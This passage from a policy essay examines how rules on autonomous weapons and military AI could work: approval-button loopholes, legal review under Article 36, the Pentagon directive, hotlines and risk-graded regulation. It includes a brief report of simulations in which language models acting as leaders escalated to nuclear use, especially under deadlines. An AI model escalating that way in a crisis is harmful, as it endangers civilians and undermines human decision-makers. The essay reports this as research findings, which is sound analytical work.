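An army can avoid a rule on autonomous weapons by adding an approval button. The version of the example munition that sends each match to an operator for approval arguably falls outside the Geneva characterisation. If a rule kept the original version away from heavy traffic, the army could fly the modified version there instead. With the deferential operator from the earlier illustration, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle would be 30% rather than 34%. IHL would still apply, but the measures specific to autonomous weapons would not.

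The same gap applies to much larger systems, including Maven and Lavender. Maven's reported role in the Minab strike is disputed. Lavender, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that defence contractors have built software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. A person may approve the final step without having chosen any of the earlier ones.

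As Shany's criticism of the category implies, this gap comes from the definition, not the idea of control, and a wider definition would bring most targeting software within the rule. That rule would help less with advice on whether to fight at all, because that decision comes before anyone uses a weapon. SIPRI warns that recommendations may bias leaders towards acting when leaders cannot see the basis for them. A guest on a podcast by Lawfare, an American national security publication, asked what it means to have a human in the loop if all that person's information comes from AI.

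Several simulations have examined how language models behave in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models make the decisions in simulated nuclear confrontations, some open-ended and some with a deadline. It scores their actions on a scale where nuclear threats and alerts start at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a median peak of 175 in the open-ended games and 900 under a deadline. Anthropic's Claude reached about 850 in both. When models de-escalated, they became less aggressive but made no concessions.

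The jump under a deadline matters most here because fast weapons would create time pressure. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five older language models, acting as national leaders, showed a similar tendency. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare.

A wargame at George Mason University's National Security Institute had a different result. In *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI-led team and a human-led team each played the US National Security Council in a crisis with China. The AI-led team was more cautious, and China invaded Taiwan. The human-led team escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down, even though the human-led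 team had decided not to defend two Taiwanese islands by force.

One run with each team is not enough to establish that caution invites invasion, but the game is a reason not to judge a model only by how peaceful its advice sounds. All these simulations also gave the models more authority than a decision-support system has. They are evidence about the advice a leader might receive, but provide little evidence about whether the leader would follow it.

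### Measures against escalation

Under the frame of strategic stability, governments ask whether a weapon makes an unwanted war more likely, rather than who controls it. They usually rely on confidence-building measures, such as notification, hotlines and codes of conduct, to lower the risk of war by misunderstanding. Enemies can agree on these measures because both want to avoid an unintended war.

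These measures are less ambitious than arms control, which limits the weapons themselves, but limits on software are hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can reveal what a weapon's software will do, and Altmann and Sauer add that an army could change the software back minutes after an inspection.

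Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. In the example of the patrolling drones, the side that fired first could explain that its drone had malfunctioned. Its opponent would have more reason to believe this if the two sides had already discussed how such systems fail.

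Horowitz acknowledges that the naval agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly and that a new one would work best in peacetime. Governments may also refuse to share information that could reveal a weapon's capabilities or help a rival improve its own weapons.

Horowitz and Paul Scharre have also suggested areas that states would keep free of autonomous weapons. An empty strip along a disputed border would directly reduce the danger from interacting swarms, because drones that stay apart are less likely to trigger each other. The strip would be easier to verify if it excluded all uncrewed weapons, since radar can detect a drone but not its level of autonomy. Altmann and Sauer also considered limits on encounters between swarms, and a rule that autonomous weapons must not attack nuclear forces. The rule would protect targets that IHL allows states to attack, but Altmann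 and Sauer doubted that capable states would accept it, because they would lose too much military advantage.

Hotlines require much less of governments. Moscow and Washington set one up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks by the end of November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, but the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls the agreement a confidence-building measure and notes that it has no means of enforcement or verification.

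The channel's usefulness will depend on details such as who staffs it and what happens after an alert. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement had explained either. According to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026), leaders might have only minutes to respond if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network. They could spend most of that time looking for the right person to call.

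### Human control of nuclear launch

Several nuclear powers have made separate promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Horowitz reports that Britain and France have taken a similar position. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also cites Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 among the laws and agreements that hinder fully autonomous nuclear decisions.

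These promises are weaker than they sound. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, the research centre that Horowitz directs, notes that governments have disavowed AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renounce them. Russia is missing from Horowitz's list of states that have made such statements. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has the most reason to want such a system, and therefore to refuse an agreement against it.

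A promise of human control over nuclear launch is easier to define than a general rule, because it concerns one decision that only a few people can make. But whoever makes that decision may have to rely on a machine's warning. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. States could agree, for instance, never to launch on a single system's warning. Perry World House thinks cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than traditional arms control. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor.

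### Do limits on use already slow escalation?

The Geneva limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements may already reduce the danger of a runaway exchange. Suppose two armies each launch 20 of the example munitions at the other's vehicles. Each munition can strike only once and flies for at most two hours, so the exchange ends within two hours and 40 strikes unless someone decides to launch more. Like a stock exchange's circuit breakers, the limits create a pause, which gives leaders a chance to use a hotline.

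This protection weakens as armies launch more weapons, because the limits apply to each weapon and do not restrict how many a state may launch. An army could launch 1,000 munitions with the same limits and make up to 1,000 strikes in two hours. By then the other government might not believe that the attack was an accident, or might be under too much pressure at home to accept an apology. Each army also sets its limits privately, so its opponent cannot count on the attack stopping.

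Limits on duration, area and targets do much less to reduce the pressure to strike first. A surprise attack on missile launchers could be over in minutes, cover a small area and hit only military targets. Even with those limits, the opponent would have the same reason to put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert.

Altmann and Sauer argue that a firm requirement of human control would restrain the race for speed. They are right if the requirement means that a person must approve each attack, because weapons on both sides would then have to wait for approval. The text adopted in September 2026 has no such requirement, so weapons on both sides could keep reacting to each other at full speed until they reached their limits.

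## What would legal review of new weapons add?

A rule on human control applies mainly when an army uses a weapon. Legal review comes earlier, while a state is still deciding whether to build or buy it. Government lawyers check whether the state's forces could use the weapon lawfully, and under what conditions. More than 170 states already have a treaty duty to do this, so rules based on legal review would mostly require governments to improve reviews they already have to conduct.

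### A review under Article 36

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty therefore runs from early research until the weapon enters service. A state that buys a finished weapon from abroad must also review it and cannot simply rely on the seller's review, because the two states may be party to different treaties and plan to use the weapon differently.

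Each state decides who does the work. Britain gives it to military lawyers, while Sweden has a standing delegation. The lawyers need engineers to explain how the weapon works, doctors to explain what it does to the body, and officers to explain how troops will use it. It makes sense to start before signing a contract, when changes are cheap, and to look again before fielding the weapon. Reviewers usually work through questions like these:

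1. Does a treaty or customary rule that binds the state already ban the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers?
2. Would it cause suffering beyond what its military purpose requires?
3. Can soldiers direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects, or is it indiscriminate by nature?
4. Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
5. Could troops use it as intended and still comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions?

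Reviewers assess a rifle using ballistic tests, medical data and accuracy figures. They can approve it, approve it with conditions such as a ban on use near homes, ask for changes or reject it. They consider the weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every abuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. Article 36 does not require a state to publish the result.

### What autonomy changes

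Reviewers of a rifle can leave most questions of distinction and proportionality to the soldier who fires it. When a weapon selects its own targets, part of that judgement is built into software, which reviewers have to assess in advance. They also have to consider where the weapon will be used, because the same munition may be lawful on an empty road but not in heavy traffic. The outcome of a review will therefore often depend on the conditions of use, and reviewers will rarely be able to give a simple yes or no.

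Test results have to replace what a commander would otherwise see and decide, and small tests do this poorly. Suppose testers show the example munition's software a number of civilian vehicles, and it mistakes 1% of them for targets. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate and shows what that range would mean in the example area, which has 500 civilian and ten armoured vehicles.

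| Civilian vehicles in the test | False matches | True error rate | Civilian share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 1% to 74% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 20% to 49% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 30% to 39% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 1% error rate after any of these tests. A reviewer could learn much about the risk to civilians only from the largest test, and only if the test vehicles resembled those in the war zone. Delegates in Geneva argued about testing in September 2026. Ukraine told the group that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, according to a United Nations transcript, and Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic" to the paragraph on testing. Britain replied that simulations may be unnecessary if testers can establish performance another way.

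Software updates cause a different problem, because they can quickly change what a munition treats as a target even after it has passed review. The Geneva drafts called for a new review of some modifications, but delegates disagreed about how large a change should trigger one. Belgium and Mexico disliked the word "substantial". Britain proposed reviewing changes with "a material impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects, because the lawyers who conduct these reviews are more used to that standard. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair adopted "material" throughout the text on 3 September, saying that words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous.

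The word "material" still leaves a gap if engineers make many small changes. Ten updates that each raise the munition's error rate by a tenth of a percentage point might each look immaterial, but together they would double the rate to 2% and raise the civilian share of matches in the example area from 34% to 51%. Reviewers can close this gap by comparing every new version with the last one they approved, rather than with the version just before it.

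A weapon that learns during its mission is even harder to review, because its software changes after testers have examined it. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons "almost certainly cannot" undergo the testing that an army needs before it can permissibly field them. An army could instead let the software learn only between missions and test a frozen version before the next launch, but the weapon would then adapt more slowly, which would make learning less useful.

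### The example munition under review

No treaty bans the example munition, and its ordinary explosive warhead raises no special concern about suffering or the environment. Soldiers can direct it at a military objective, for instance by sending it over a road that carries only military traffic, so it is not indiscriminate by nature. A competent reviewer would probably approve it with conditions.

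A ban on use in towns would be a weak condition, because the 500 civilian vehicles could be on a motorway in open country. A cap on civilian traffic would be better but still unreliable, because the civilian share of matches also depends on how many armoured vehicles are present. With a cap of 50 civilian vehicles, that share would be at most 5% if all ten armoured vehicles were there, but could reach 21% if only two were.

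The civilian share of matches depends on the ratio of civilian to armoured vehicles, not on the size of the area. With five civilian vehicles for every armoured one, there are 0.05 false matches for every 0.95 correct ones, so 5% of matches are civilian. If the test covered only 1,000 vehicles, the true error rate could be as high as 1.8%, and a cautious reviewer who wanted to keep the civilian share at 5% would allow fewer than three civilian vehicles per armoured one. IHL sets no figure, so the reviewer would have to justify choosing 5%.

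Either limit would rule out the launch in the original example, where there are 50 civilian vehicles for every armoured one. The officer would also have a number to check, which the control measures adopted in Geneva do not provide. The condition works only if the officer is told about it and someone can estimate the civilian traffic and the number of enemy vehicles.

If the army instead fielded the version that asks an operator to approve each match, the reviewers should also seek evidence about the operator. The same software poses very different risks with a vigilant operator than with one who defers to it, and testing only the software would miss this difference.

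### Which states review weapons, and do all of them have to?

Nobody keeps an official count of the states that review their weapons. Most estimates have put the number known to have a regular procedure at about 20 or fewer, although other states may review weapons without saying so. Whether a state has joined the protocol is a poor guide to whether it reviews its weapons. The United States began reviewing weapons in 1974, before the protocol existed, and has never ratified it. Russia and China are parties but publish little about their procedures. Ukraine said in Geneva that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none.

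States outside the protocol, which also include Israel, India and Turkey, would have to conduct reviews only if customary law required it. Customary law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law demands it. The ICRC and others have argued that the duty to review follows from every state's duty to avoid using unlawful weapons, which it can hardly meet without checking them. Sceptics answer that reviews by 20 or so states do not make a general practice, and that a government may review its weapons as a matter of policy, without believing that the law requires it.

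The sceptics seem right about Article 36 as a formal procedure. But a state that fielded an autonomous weapon without any check would struggle to show that it had taken feasible precautions in attack. Some duty to investigate therefore probably exists under rules that already bind everyone.

The September 2026 text avoids the dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a January consultation in which participants complained that the draft treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations. By the last day, the paragraph on legal reviews, number 37 in the final text, was one of those that used "must". In exchange, states with different treaty obligations got flexibility. The chair had amended the paragraph the day before to address "varying national obligations", and Turkey put on record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations,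 as a United Nations transcript shows.

For a state outside the protocol, then, the word "must" may add nothing enforceable. Ukraine, which called weapons review "an emerging standard of international law", hoped that adopting the paragraph would still help the standard develop. That is plausible, since repeated consensus texts can influence what governments regard as normal, but the process is slow.

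### How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

The most detailed public procedure is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), although the United States is outside the protocol. The directive updates a 2012 version, keeps its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and still does not define "appropriate".

The directive adds a senior review to the ordinary legal one. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding. The head of research must also approve it the first time, and the head of acquisition the second.

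Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to non-targets and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop or request further input from an operator. The officials also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

Before the department can field these weapons, it needs a full legal review and test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts. Testing must show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended. The department must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail. Later software changes require further testing, and senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially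 differ" from those approved.

Many weapons don't need the senior review. The main exemption covers supervised systems, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against incoming missiles and other objects. The directive doesn't apply to mines. The example munition would need both approvals, because it searches for targets and its crew has specified only a type of vehicle. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank is not. The Geneva chair made the same distinction in September. The version with an approval button would avoid senior review only if the Pentagon did not intend it to attack by itself in any mode.

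Despite this detail, the directive is permissive. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Its glossary allows some risk of hitting the wrong target and rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but a separate paragraph still requires legal review.

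Outsiders cannot judge how strictly officials apply these rules, or even whether the reviews reject any weak designs. After the 2023 update, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the review of any individual weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a definition that does not require anyone to approve an attack.

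American and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed from the text on the last day of the Geneva talks in September, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Xinhua's Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. A government can require its own weapons to be reliable and refuse to promise this to other states without strictly contradicting itself, but it can change its own policy whenever it likes.

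Another clause in the memorandum bars companies from materially modifying an AI system that the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. This could help reviewers, because a supplier should not be able to invalidate a review with an unapproved update. The clause is also meant to prevent suppliers from switching their systems off.

The Pentagon has also pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March it took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If "any lawful use" is the standard, legal review becomes the main remaining limit, and the department that wants the weapon conducts the review.

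A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Horowitz was calmer, telling Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" and that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, thought the deadline was tight.

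The deadline passed without a public result. In late September the government had still not released a new version, according to Tan.

One proposal for the rewrite would widen the review considerably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. Depending on where officials drew the line, senior reviewers could have to review parts of a program like Maven. Article 36 arguably covers such software already, because it applies to new "means or methods" of warfare as well as weapons. Legal review could then close part of the gap that the Geneva characterisation leaves around decision-support systems.

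### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 five days after the president's order. The draft would write the existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove it just by issuing a new directive. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as the Arms Control Association reports, tries to give it some content:

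- Operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end an attack.
- The system must have fail-safes that allow manual control.
- It must record the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a stricter proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

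Read literally, the supervision requirement is stricter than anything in the directive. If the example munition flew beyond radio range, nobody could supervise it or call it off, so it might fail the requirement however carefully its crew had planned the launch. The Pentagon would probably argue for a looser reading, and the draft leaves some room for one. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve, though it would require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of safety testing with Congress.

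The repository may be the most valuable part. Near misses are more common than disasters, and a record of them would show whether error rates in testing match those in actual use. Reviewers currently have little way to learn that they approved a weapon they should have rejected.

But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and gave much of the checking to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Fewer testers would then have to examine more weapons against a longer list of criteria.

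### Certification in place of control

The former fighter pilot who recounted the Black Hawk shootdown in Technology and Society wants to make testing the centre of regulation, replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The weapon's makers and buyers would then have to prove, to international standards that do not exist yet, that it recognises such targets and responds to unexpected events better than people would in similar circumstances.

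The proposal would put the burden of proof on industry and the armed forces, and it would end American manufacturers' current protection from liability for battlefield accidents. In 2019 the author thought that a Tomahawk missile aimed at a fixed, well-mapped building would already pass the review. The author also believes that if a weapon that finds moving targets ever passed, armies would have a duty to use it.

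Certification has a clear advantage over an approval button because it requires evidence that fewer mistakes will happen. But the author conceded that engineers in 2019 did not know how to predict when image-recognition software would fail, and the problem is worst in conditions that nobody thought to test.

"Better than a human" is also an incomplete standard. Suppose a helicopter crew would mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for the armoured type that the example munition targets. The munition's error rate of 1% is half that, but a third of its matches in the example area would still be civilian. The crew could look at the traffic and turn back. A fair comparison has to include that choice, so it must compare whole missions and not just error rates.

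The Minab strike exposes a weakness in how people choose targets. The missile apparently did what its makers would have certified it to do, and whoever accepted the site as a military target made the mistake. The author, writing about the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, accepts that such mistakes happen but says the line of accountability is "quite clear". It has not been clear after Minab. Certification would therefore complement human control over the choice of targets, and could replace human control only in the narrower task of recognising targets.

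### States as judges of their own weapons

Legal review would face much weaker political objections than a control rule. Russia and the United States oppose a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is sufficient, as bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. The American delegation had also objected in 2025 that human control is "not a requirement under IHL", in Reaching Critical Will's paraphrase. Neither objection works against legal review, because a government that relies on existing law can hardly refuse to explain how it applies that law to its own weapons. One review also affects every copy of a weapon, whereas a control rule depends on thousands of officers following it under pressure.

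The same features make legal review weak. Reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and may have to report a serious problem after the ministry has spent billions. No outside body can stop a state from fielding a munition, whereas aviation regulators can ground an aircraft against its manufacturer's wishes. Standards also differ between states. One state might limit the example munition to roads where 5% of matches would be civilian, another might accept 30%, and both could report that the munition had passed legal review. Because reviewers assess only whether a use is lawful, they would approve the patrolling drones that might start a war by accident.

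Most proposals for improving legal reviews involve sharing practice. Britain told the Geneva group that the legal-review measure was particularly valuable for its sentence encouraging states to exchange practice voluntarily, because this could build international confidence. Australia has brought government experts together three times since 2023 to describe their national procedures. These exchanges help states that want to set up a procedure, but a government can describe an excellent process without revealing whether it follows it.

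Shared test cases would reveal more. UNIDIR has prepared a field manual with realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and questions about IHL, and it ran workshops on such scenarios during the September session, according to UNODA. Each state could review the same imaginary munition under its own procedure and publish the conditions it would impose. No state would have to disclose a real weapon, its source code or its training data, and a difference between 5% and 30% would be visible at once.

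Governments could also publish how many autonomous weapons they have reviewed, and how many they restricted or refused. These figures would need careful interpretation, because developers may abandon weapons they expect to fail before submitting them for review. Still, a state that had approved every weapon without conditions for ten years would need to explain why.

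## What would rules graded by risk add?

Legal review separates a weapon's lawful uses from its unlawful ones. Rules graded by risk also distinguish among the lawful uses. Officials estimate how likely a weapon is to cause harm and how grave the harm would be, and the people who build, approve and use it have stricter duties when the risk is higher. A gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea might need only ordinary testing and a sailor to watch it, while a munition that searches a busy road might need a minister's approval and a person to confirm each target.

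The European Union's AI Act, a civilian law, already sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, but it does not regulate autonomous weapons. States meeting in Geneva affirmed in 2019 that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying new weapons technology, but they did not agree on how to do it. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose a method in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

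### What makes a weapon risky

Blanchard and colleagues adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that divides risk into four factors. Most of the variables that diplomats argue about fit under one of them:

- Hazard is the source of the danger. It depends on the type of target, the warhead, how far and how long the weapon flies, how often it can attack and how predictable its software is.
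- Exposure is what lies within the weapon's reach, including civilians, the army's own troops, bridges and groundwater.
- Vulnerability is how badly those people and things would suffer. It is higher for people who cannot leave the area or don't know that the weapon is in use.
- Response is whatever reduces the harm, such as a boundary the weapon will not cross, a time limit, a remote off switch or an outside audit.

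These factors can make each other worse. A longer flight leaves more time for traffic to change, and if the weapon flies out of radio range, its operator can no longer call off the attack. An official who checked each limit separately could miss how they interact. The framework also includes outside pressures, such as a government rushing a weapon into service before testers have finished, and the risk that an overly strict rule keeps out a weapon that would have spared civilians.

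### From a rating to a duty

To turn these factors into a rating, Blanchard and colleagues use a risk matrix, a grid that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. They offer this one as an illustration:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
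| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

A government could set a rule for each risk rating. It might leave negligible risks to the officer in charge, require a person to confirm every target when the risk is high, and prohibit extreme risks. If hitting a civilian vehicle counts as serious harm, the example munition's 34% chance of doing so makes its risk high, so a person would have to confirm each match.

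The grid's ratings also depend heavily on where its designers draw the lines. A 19% chance of serious harm is rated negligible and a 21% chance high, with no step between them. Few people living beside the road would call a one in five chance of a deadly mistake negligible. The researchers acknowledge that critics have found many faults in such grids, and they discuss replacing the steps with continuous scales. That would remove the sudden jump, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

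The rating also depends on what officials count as one use. Suppose an army restricts the munition so that each launch has a 5% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, a risk classed as negligible on the grid. If it launches 20 in a day over similar areas, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the risk becomes extreme. Rules graded by risk would therefore have to cover whole operations as well as single launches. Otherwise, a large army could carry out an operation with an extreme overall risk because each launch was rated negligible.

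Following the risk analyst Terje Aven, Blanchard and colleagues would also record whether the knowledge behind each probability is strong, medium or weak. A harm that looks less than 20% likely on weak evidence could then receive the same rating as one that is 20% to 40% likely on strong evidence. A manufacturer that had tested the munition's software on only 100 civilian vehicles would face heavier duties than one that had tested it on 10,000, even if both reported a 1% error rate. Unlike a simple pass or fail, this gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for better tests.

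A risk scheme can also count harms that IHL barely restricts, such as an accidental war started by opposing drone patrols. Regulators who treated such a war as a major harm could impose strict duties on the patrols. Its likelihood would be hard to estimate, because a false alarm does not always start a war and there is no record of such incidents.

### Confining the example munition

The presence of civilians is the variable that matters most for the example munition. If there are *C* civilian vehicles and *T* armoured ones in the area, the civilian share of its nominations is:

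0.01*C* / (0.01*C* + 0.95*T*)

If the army confines the munition to a place and time where only 50 civilian vehicles are present and all ten targets remain, this share falls from 34% to 5% without a reviewer. In the original area, even a vigilant reviewer reduced it only to 10%. The table shows the results under less favourable conditions.

| Civilian vehicles | Armoured vehicles | Error rate | False nominations | Correct nominations | Civilian share |
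|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 1% | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 50 | 10 | 1% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 50 | 5 | 1% | 0.5 | 4.75 | 10% |
| 50 | 5 | 3% | 1.5 | 4.75 | 24% |
| 150 | 5 | 3% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |

Choosing where and when to use an autonomous weapon can protect civilians better than having a person approve each strike. This is a strong argument against treating human approval as the only adequate form of control.

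The munition still needs someone to choose the road and the hour, and to know how much traffic to expect and how many targets are there. With five targets instead of ten, the civilian share of nominations roughly doubles to 10%, even though the traffic and the software are the same. If the traffic estimate and the error rate are also each too low by a factor of three, almost half of the nominations are civilian, which is worse than in the original area.

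The most dangerous mistake would be to launch after the targets have left. Any match the munition made would then be false, and the chance that it would mistake at least one of the 50 civilian vehicles for a target is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. A limit on civilian traffic would not prevent such a launch, so a sensible rule would also require a recent sighting of the targets.

Confinement also has a military drawback. The enemy may travel only on busy roads, and an enemy that learned the limit could deliberately stay close to civilian traffic. The army would then have to wait, use another weapon or accept the heavier duties of a higher tier. A graded rule allows all three, whereas a flat ban on using the weapon in heavy traffic would remove the last option.

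### Britain's risk ratings

Britain already grades military AI by risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires officials to rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by impact and likelihood. Critical and severe risks need approval from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, from ministers. Major risks need approval from a body that oversees the whole department, and the organisation running the project approves moderate and minor ones. The directive gives special attention to AI that contributes to the use of physical force.

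The directive also requires project teams to show that a system meets its performance targets, with greater confidence where the risk of failure is higher. They must define the conditions in which the system will operate and restrict it, for instance by place, time or function. They must also show that it behaves safely outside those conditions, and monitor its performance and surroundings once it is in use. If severe harm is occurring or imminent, they must halt the system until they can manage the risk.

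Unlike the Geneva characterisation, JSP 936 covers decision-support software. Adding an approval button to the example munition would not take it outside the directive, and software like Maven would also need a risk rating. Grading by risk has the advantage that it starts from possible harm, so there is less need to decide which systems count as autonomous.

A weakness of the directive is that the level of approval depends on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". A project team that promised to use the munition only where 50 civilian vehicles and ten targets are present could report a low residual risk and get approval at a lower level, even though the promise might not hold in war. A more cautious scheme would also consider the risk if the main safeguard failed, which for this munition would return to 34%.

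Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials rate projects. The toolkit for the ethical risk assessment is in the directive's second part, which is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for ministry project teams. The UK Defence Journal reports that each of the ministry's major organisations has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. Under JSP 936, these officers have some latitude, since ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, but they should ensure that someone identifies and manages the risks of such trade-offs.

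### Two international texts

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023, contains ten measures but does not sort systems into tiers by risk. Two measures resemble grading, in that they say senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications" and testing should be "appropriate and rigorous". Other measures are the same for every system, such as that it should have well-defined uses and that states should have safeguards against failure, including the ability to switch it off.

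A Pentagon adviser who had worked on the declaration explained the intention more clearly. Steene and Jenks (2023), in a commentary with the same title, write that testing and safeguards should become stricter as the consequences of failure grow more serious. They also point out that the measure on senior oversight does not apply to use. A senior official might therefore approve the example munition for service but have no say in whether an officer later launches it into heavy traffic, even though traffic determines most of the risk. Other measures cover use, but only through training, legal compliance and "appropriate care".

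Vergun reports in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by mid-November 2023. Its flexibility probably helped. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government decides for itself which applications are "high-consequence". Two governments could therefore treat the same munition quite differently and both claim to follow the declaration.

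The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), whose 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, argues that armies should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start instead of checking for it at the end. One of the report's five core recommendations asks states for national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. Those policies should include risk assessments, training and rigorous testing, but the core recommendations don't define risk levels or thresholds.

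The commission does propose one rule that does not depend on a risk estimate. It wants states to agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision to use nuclear weapons stays under human control. It weakens this rule by saying states could make the commitment through national policy declarations, which a later government could withdraw.

GC REAIM also found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. A risk scheme that counts a weapon's benefits as well as its dangers should therefore give little weight to a manufacturer's claim that the weapon will save civilians, unless the manufacturer has data to support it.

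### When war differs from the trials

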